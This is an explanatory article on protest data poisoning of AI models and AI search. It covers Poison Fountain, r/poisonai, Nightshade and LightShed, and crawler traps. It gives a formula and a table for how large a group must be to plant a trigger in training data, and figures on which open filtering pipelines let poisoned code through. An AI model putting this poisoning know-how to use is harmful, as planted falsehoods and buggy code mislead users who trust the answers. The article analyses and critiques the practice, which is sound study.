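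Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash, told AdNews that such groups do much the same thing as brands trying to get into AI answers. He doesn't expect AI companies to give up on Reddit because of them. He said the companies are running short of human writing and will accept some poisoned content to get the grammar, vocabulary and jargon that human writing provides.

### How large a group does it take?

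Before chatbots became popular, researchers were already studying the bargaining power people have because technology companies depend on data from the public. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to use that power. People can withhold or delete their data (a "data strike"), poison it, or give it to a competitor ("conscious data contribution").

Poisoning may be the most powerful of the three for a small group if it goes undetected, because one bad page might do more damage than one missing page. A company that detects a bad page can remove it, which has the same effect as the owner going on strike. Losing one page, or even a million, hardly harms a collection of billions of documents.

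Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be. They considered a company that trains a classifier, a program that gives each input a label. A group supplies a share α of the training data. Its members all add the same signal to their data, such as an unusual phrase, and attach the label they want. The group's success, S, is how often the trained classifier gives that label when it sees the signal. For a classifier that fits its training data as well as possible,

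S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal, and Δ measures how strongly that data favours some other label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always).

Solving for α gives the size of group that guarantees a chosen level of success:

α = Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ)

The table applies this to a group that wants to succeed 90% of the time when all the other data conflicts with its goal (Δ = 1).

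| How common the signal already is | Share of the data that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |

These shares are enough, but a smaller group may also succeed. Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing website, in more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model, and the results closely matched the theory. The formula applies only loosely to chatbots, because they write text instead of choosing labels.

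The formula explains why a rare signal needs so few people. If nobody else uses the phrase, ξ is zero and the formula sets no minimum share, though a model still needs enough examples to learn from. For a common fact, ξ is much larger, so the group must be much larger too.

The same reasoning roughly applies to AI search, where a handful of retrieved pages compete. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) reports that in the Cornell experiments, spreading the message over several sources raised the share of answers that mentioned an invented product to as much as 62%.

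A group that wants to make a model worse in general can't rely on a rare signal, because it wants errors in answers to everything. In the formula, ξ becomes 1, and with Δ also at 1, the formula guarantees nothing until the group supplies more than half of all the data. Even that assumes its members agree on the same wrong answers. If a thousand people each plant a different bug, no single bug gains much support.

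If Poison Fountain's organisers vary the code, it becomes harder for a filter to recognise, but a model also has fewer consistent errors to learn.

### From a poisoned page to a change of policy

For poisoned training data to put pressure on a company, the company's crawler has to collect it, and it has to get past the company's filters. It then has to harm the model noticeably, in a way the company can't fix cheaply. Finally, the company has to respond by paying, asking permission or slowing down.

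At about four bytes per token, a terabyte of text is roughly 250 billion tokens, so serving a terabyte a day for two months would match a 15-trillion-token training collection. But AI companies would keep only part of that text, since search engines and many other programs also follow links. The Discourse add-on also tells crawlers by default not to fetch the poisoned pages, so a company whose crawler obeys such requests won't collect them. This is fair to companies that respect a site's wishes, but it means the poisoned pages can harm only the companies that don't.

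Removing duplicates won't catch the code, because each page is different. Some programmers on Hacker News thought that simple statistical tests would catch it. That seems too confident, since detectors of that kind did badly on fluent planted text in the Cornell experiments, and code from a language model probably looks just as ordinary. Others pointed out that an AI company can download the poison and use it to train a better filter. Developers can also run code to see whether it works, which they can't do with prose. One participant replied that a filter strict enough to remove all the bad data would also remove a lot of good data.

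The argument that poisoning puts pressure on AI companies is weakest in its claim that planted content harms their models. Public code already contains many mistakes, and models still learn to write working programs from it. If a pretrained model makes errors about as often as they appear in its training text, faulty code making up 0.1% of its training code would add about one bad program in a thousand. Developers then train the model further by running the programs it writes and rewarding those that pass tests, which works directly against planted bugs. The false-capital experiments gave no good reason to expect errors to spread from code to other subjects.

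Retraining a poisoned model from scratch would be very expensive, but further training on clean data may weaken the poison enough, as a researcher quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Fortune* suggested. A company can also go back to a copy of the web from before the poison appeared. It can't rely on old copies forever, because a model needs recent text to know about recent events, and poisoning that text could raise the company's costs. Several people on Hacker News, including some who thought the project pointless, expected it to make preparing data more expensive.

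If a company found that poison had damaged its model, it could filter more strictly, use older text, have models write more of the training text, or buy text from a large publisher. Only the last option involves paying for writing, and the money would go to the publisher, not the protesters. Higher costs might even help the largest companies, because new competitors would find them harder to afford. One critic did not think the leading developers would ever give up, and thought the poisoners would only make models "unstable and unsafe", which is what people who fear AI want to avoid.

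A supporter of the project answered that even a temporary setback would gain time for other action. This aim is coherent and doesn't require companies to pay anyone, but it still depends on harming the models enough to delay them, which is the weakest step in the argument.

Poisoning through search avoids most of these difficulties. It works without damaging the model, and the company can see the result in public. But DuckDuckGo responded to the rabies hoax only by promising better defences, and it kept using other people's pages.

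### What happened with poisoned images

Artists began poisoning images well before Poison Fountain appeared. Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago described Nightshade in 2023 and released it in January 2024. The software changes a picture in small ways that people barely notice. An image model might then detect the features of a cat in a picture of a dog that is still captioned "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when someone asks for dogs. GZERO Media's *Warning* describes this as a defensive use of poisoning by copyright holders.

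In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt the response to a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. So few were enough because, although such models learn from millions or billions of images, relatively few show any one thing. The damage also spread to related ideas, and poisoning many subjects together made the model worse at generating images in general.

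This is the best evidence for the protesters' theory because it shows that many narrow attacks can together cause broad damage, at least in a laboratory where the researchers control how much poison the model receives. The pictures also reinforce each other, unlike random bugs in code, because everyone who poisons "dog" in the same way pushes the model in the same direction.

In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues introduced LightShed, a tool that removes such changes. They trained it on pictures with and without the poison to recognise and subtract the pattern that Nightshade adds. It identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. It also worked to some extent against other protection tools it hadn't seen in training. The researchers said they built it to expose a weakness that artists should know about, but a company could build something similar without telling anyone.

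Artists are at a lasting disadvantage. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues described this problem in 2021 in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Someone who posts a protected photograph can't change the copies that others have already collected, so the protection has to defeat every method invented later, while a company can keep the picture and wait for one that works. The researchers tested an earlier tool from the same Chicago laboratory, and newer recognition systems overcame it.

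Nightshade's makers had warned that it might not work forever. They say their goal is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that licensing becomes a realistic alternative, rather than to break models. Since LightShed came out, Shan has defended Nightshade as a deterrent, one of many obstacles that might persuade companies to work with artists.

On this view, a company will buy licences once they cost less than scraping and cleaning the data plus the risk of being sued. Nightshade raises the cost of cleaning, but LightShed shows that the increase may be small. Once a company has trained a removal tool, running it on another picture costs little compared with training an image model. The company would still have to pay to check all its pictures for the few that are poisoned, and to develop new versions of the tool for new versions of Nightshade.

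Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much poisoning costs them. No large image-generation company is known to have reported damage from Nightshade or to have bought licences because of it, but these companies would have little reason to admit either.

### What has changed company conduct?

No AI company appears to have announced a change to its scraping, licensing or release plans because of protest poisoning. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a summary of a MakeUseOf article, most large AI companies rarely comment on the subject. OpenAI is one of the few to have acknowledged that its bots encounter poisoning attempts, but this acknowledgement doesn't show that the attempts worked.

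Google has come to rely more on AI answers. In May 2026, four months after r/poisonai began, it announced that AI would become the standard layer of its search, Exame reports. In July, a month after the rabies hoax on DuckDuckGo, it merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one product.

r/poisonai's activity may burden Reddit more than it burdens AI companies. Reddit told AdNews that it has expanded its use of language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour. It said recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Most of this content is presumably advertising rather than protest, but Reddit has to look for both.

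Blocking crawlers has had a more visible effect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that restrictions added in a single year put about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, off limits, including over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These restrictions are mostly requests that a crawler can ignore, but a site can also refuse to serve a crawler it recognises. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

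Cloudflare also offers AI Labyrinth, which leads unwelcome crawlers through an endless series of machine-written pages. According to Rambler, the Associated Press and Condé Nast have started using it. Cloudflare used real scientific facts in these pages to avoid spreading misinformation. The pages still waste a crawler's time and computing power, so a site can make unwanted scraping more expensive without publishing anything false.

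Blocking crawlers can also hinder useful work. Tori Noble wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that publishers and technology companies are threatening the open web, partly by trying to write their business models into internet standards. The Internet Archive uses the same automated access to preserve old pages, and journalists use it to investigate discrimination. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can slow sites down or knock them offline.

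The largest payment has come from a lawsuit. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case brought by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement gives companies a strong reason to avoid pirated copies but a weaker one to ask for permission.

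Many protesters say they want licences, and AI companies have signed them without any need for poisoning. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its users' conversations, even though they were obviously full of jokes. When the companies announced the deal, people joked that it would make Google's AI dumber, as 404 Media recalled after the glue-on-pizza answer, which came from an 11-year-old Reddit post.

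Reddit could charge because it controls access to a lot of writing that Google can't easily get elsewhere. An individual artist or blogger doesn't have that control, which is a large part of why poisoning appeals to them. Reddit's agreement with Google doesn't pay the people who wrote the posts.

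## Who is harmed when poisoning works?

Poisoning can hurt an AI company only by first giving its users worse answers. Vincent and colleagues accept this, though they treat poisoning in *Data Leverage* as a possible bargaining tool for the public. They compare poisoning to lying on a dating site, which may protect the liar's privacy but gives everyone else worse matches. Critics go further and call poisoning self-defeating for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

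### The people who ask the questions

The harm from a false answer depends on whether the reader can tell that it's false, and on what they do if they can't. Someone who reads that Donald Trump died of rabies can check in seconds and has little to act on. Someone who gets a fraudster's number instead of a company's support line may lose money before finding out. TechRadar describes a hypothetical medical assistant that gives excellent advice except about one condition. The flaw would be hard to notice because the assistant's other answers would be right.

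By this measure, r/poisonai's jokes are fairly harmless and Poison Fountain's output is worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of Poison Fountain's responses and checked 322 by hand. Of these, 68% contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. One piece of code was supposed to save a list, but saved an empty value whenever the list had something in it. A programmer who got code like that from a chatbot could lose data without knowing that a protest was the cause. But the researchers didn't train any models on this material, so they didn't show that any user would receive such code.

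The protesters' best reply is that obvious satire misleads few people who see the original, but an AI answer can leave out the signs that it's a joke. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Thomas Germain says the systems seemed to take his hot-dog ranking more seriously for a while after he added a line to the page saying it was "not satire". The subject of the joke matters too, since the advice to put glue on pizza also began as one.

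Another reply is that poisoning only exposes a weakness that others already exploit. In the Hacker News discussion that atomic128 started, one person asked what would happen if somebody died after following a poisoned chatbot's medical advice. Another answered that asking a chatbot for medical advice is already unsafe. This argument has some merit, since sellers and fraudsters do use the same methods, but it justifies a demonstration, not a continuing campaign. People learned something from Germain's page because he told them about it, and they can't learn the same way from a planted bug that nobody knows about.

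### Open projects and small developers

Large companies can pay for licensed text and for staff to clean their data. Developers of open models rely more on public datasets and published filtering pipelines. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested four of these pipelines on Poison Fountain's output.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output kept | Unfiltered real material kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
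| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The text pipelines look worse here than they are, because they discard non-English pages and only 28% of the real web pages were in English. The code result is more worrying, because about 65% of the checked code that passed the StarCoder2 filter was defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

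So far, though, very little poison seems to have reached the open collections. The researchers found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own site in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. They also searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents for pages from a crawler trap called Nepenthes and found one page. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so it would include Poison Fountain's code only if somebody uploaded that code to one. Open developers are more exposed than OpenAI, but there is no sign yet that protesters have done them much damage.

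The risk is probably greater for small languages and specialist models, because a few thousand false pages would compete with less honest text there.

Poisoned pages have also reached a crawler that obeys sites' refusals, although protesters could argue that they only poison scrapers that ignore refusals. A site can state its refusals in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to collect. Poison Fountain's site returns generated text for every address, including robots.txt itself, and the public Nepenthes site leaves its trap open to crawlers. Common Crawl, a non-profit that follows robots.txt, therefore collected pages from both. What the commercial crawlers collected is unknown because their operators don't publish it.

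### Readers and site owners

False text on a web page can directly mislead people who read it. Vincent and colleagues think that poisoning shared resources such as Wikipedia would very probably do much more harm than good, because it would mislead readers around the world and damage the products of organisations that protesters had no quarrel with.

This objection is much weaker against tools that send false text only to crawlers. It also hardly applies to the technique in *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which replaces letters with lookalikes so people can still read the original words. The paper defends data poisoning as a rough response to unequal data ownership, data exploitation and privacy violations.

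Tools aimed at crawlers can still put site owners at risk. A website that joins Poison Fountain passes on whatever the service sends. The service's developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without the site owners doing anything. One person on Hacker News warned that an owner who relays another server's output without seeing it could end up hosting something they would never choose to publish.

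### Do attacks improve the defences?

Published poison can help a company train a better filter, as LightShed showed with images, but this seems harder with text. All 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl were different, so a developer can't find more of them by matching known copies. A classifier that rates web pages for educational value scored Poison Fountain's text slightly higher than ordinary FineWeb pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the checklist that their human reviewers had used to find defects. The models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

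Blocking known sources is easier. The researchers used addresses that members had posted on Reddit to find three of the poisoning sites in Common Crawl, and an AI company can read the same posts. A campaign that needs volunteers has to advertise, though this method wouldn't catch a site that joined quietly.

Better filters would defeat protesters who want worse models, but they would help users, because a filter that could recognise false statements would also block those planted by sellers and propagandists.

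### Archives shut out along with AI

Websites have restricted access so far mainly in response to scraping, though some critics also blame poisoning for making the web less open. Fortune (2026) cites Wired's count of 241 sites, including USA Today and the New York Times, that block the crawler of the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* gives a higher figure for local news alone.

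Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive instead of from the publishers' own sites. This is plausible, since a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Archive in major AI training collections, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. The Archive says it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for new scraping patterns.

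The harm falls on people who have nothing to do with AI. The EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that an archived copy is often the only reliable record of how a news story first read. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a local newsletter in New York state, relies on archived articles from local papers that have closed. The director of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine calls this harm "collateral damage" in the conflict between AI companies and publishers, according to *Wayback Machine Director* (2026).

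As *terms.txt* (2026) explains, robots.txt cannot distinguish a commercial training crawler from an archive or research crawler, so a publisher that wants to stop one may block them all. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 71 domains that block every crawler. Longpre and colleagues found that by April 2024, OpenAI's crawlers could no longer collect 25.9% of the text from the most important sites in C4, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 3.2% for the Internet Archive's. Companies with money can sometimes buy back access. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that some popular sites had lifted their restrictions, probably in part because they had signed licensing deals.

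Barring AI crawlers can also make the text they still collect less accurate. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

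If crawlers obey news sites' requests not to be crawled, the news they can collect for free will increasingly come from unreliable sites. How much this affects models is unknown, because companies can license articles and filter out bad sites. But openly refusing crawlers can have the same side effect as poisoning, and developers who can't afford licences probably suffer most.

### If the fear is dangerous AI

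Poison Fountain's organisers want to slow AI down because they think it threatens humanity. Poison may delay a model's release, but only if the company notices the damage and takes time to fix it. Damage that the company misses is more likely to last, and it leaves the released model less reliable than its makers believe. In Alber and colleagues' medical experiment, standard benchmarks failed to detect the planted falsehoods.

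One person on Hacker News suggested that poisoning might speed up AI development in the long run by forcing researchers to invent better ways of filtering training data. Both this suggestion and the claim that poisoning will delay AI are speculation.

A better reply is that public distrust of AI would be healthy. In the same discussion, someone wrote that "loss in trust of LLM output cannot come soon enough". Schneier also expects people to trust these systems widely, even though the systems don't deserve it. Publicised failures do some good if they teach people to check sources.

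But people lose trust only over errors they discover. A hidden bug makes a model less reliable while people still trust it as much as before, which is the worst combination for anyone who fears AI. The hot-dog ranking could make people more sceptical without making any model worse at its work.

### Crawler traps with and without false text

Many website owners object to crawlers simply because of the load they put on their sites. The developer of Nepenthes, who calls himself Aaron, built it after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he hoped to give "teeth" to robots.txt. Studies disagree on how many AI crawlers ignore the file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite one that found major crawlers generally obey it and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because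 some scrapers use another crawler's name.

Aaron told 404 Media that Nepenthes generates random links that always point back to itself, so a simple crawler keeps following them. Nepenthes fills its pages with babble, which is text generated from word patterns in real prose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested a similar trap, Iocaine. Their crawl of an ordinary test site ended after 395 requests. They stopped their crawl of Iocaine at 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still to visit.

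Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth serves accurate text, unlike Nepenthes, which serves babble. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a scraper alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. The Labyrinth instead adds links that human visitors can't see. Cloudflare shows these links only to suspected scrapers and tells search engines not to index the linked pages.

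Cloudflare says it keeps the text accurate to avoid spreading misinformation, and Hackaday (2025) points out that the text could end up in training data. The trap also helps Cloudflare identify scrapers, since hardly any human would follow four links into it. Cloudflare uses what it learns to protect its other customers.

The traps' endless links waste a crawler's time whatever the pages contain, but nonsense text is a poor way to poison a model. Only 0% to 6.7% of the pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine passed the open text filters. The Nepenthes page that reached FineWeb describes "the Red Sox against the Dutch", which is unlikely to mislead anyone. However, pages from a blogger's home-made trap passed FineWeb's filters 69% of the time because of their formatting.

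Babble does have the advantage that a small site can generate it with little computing power and no language model. Accurate text may also be useful to the scraper, and Cloudflare's post includes no estimate of how much of scrapers' resources the Labyrinth uses up. For a site owner who only wants to be left alone, these are small drawbacks compared with adding falsehoods to the web.

Most people who resist AI already use other methods. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied Reddit communities devoted to arguing about AI and found that only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed there involved data poisoning. Altering images was much more common, although the researchers counted Nightshade as image alteration.

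People can also help a competitor by giving it their data. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that if a fifth of a system's users did this, the rival could reach about 80% of the best performance it could get with everyone's data, because the first data a system receives improves it most. This approach suits recommendation services better than chatbots, which need far more text than a group of volunteers could supply.

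### Planting a falsehood as a test

Journalists and researchers who plant falsehoods to test AI systems can also mislead strangers. Germain limited this risk by choosing a subject nobody would act on, naming real journalists only with their permission, and publishing what he had done. The bixonimania test was riskier because it involved a made-up disease.

Other researchers avoid the public web altogether. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned datasets could lead AI systems that do scientific research to false results. The researchers kept the datasets off the public internet and behind a password, which they consider the only ethical way to run a realistic test. They advise against using the method for real. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran their traps privately and released none of the poisoned material.

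The position in *Distributed Denial of Science* seems too strict. A private test can't show whether a search engine would have ranked the false page or whether a moderator would have deleted it. Germain's live test answered the first question without putting anyone in obvious danger. But copies of a false page may remain online after the tester deletes it, so choosing a harmless subject matters more than promising to clean up.
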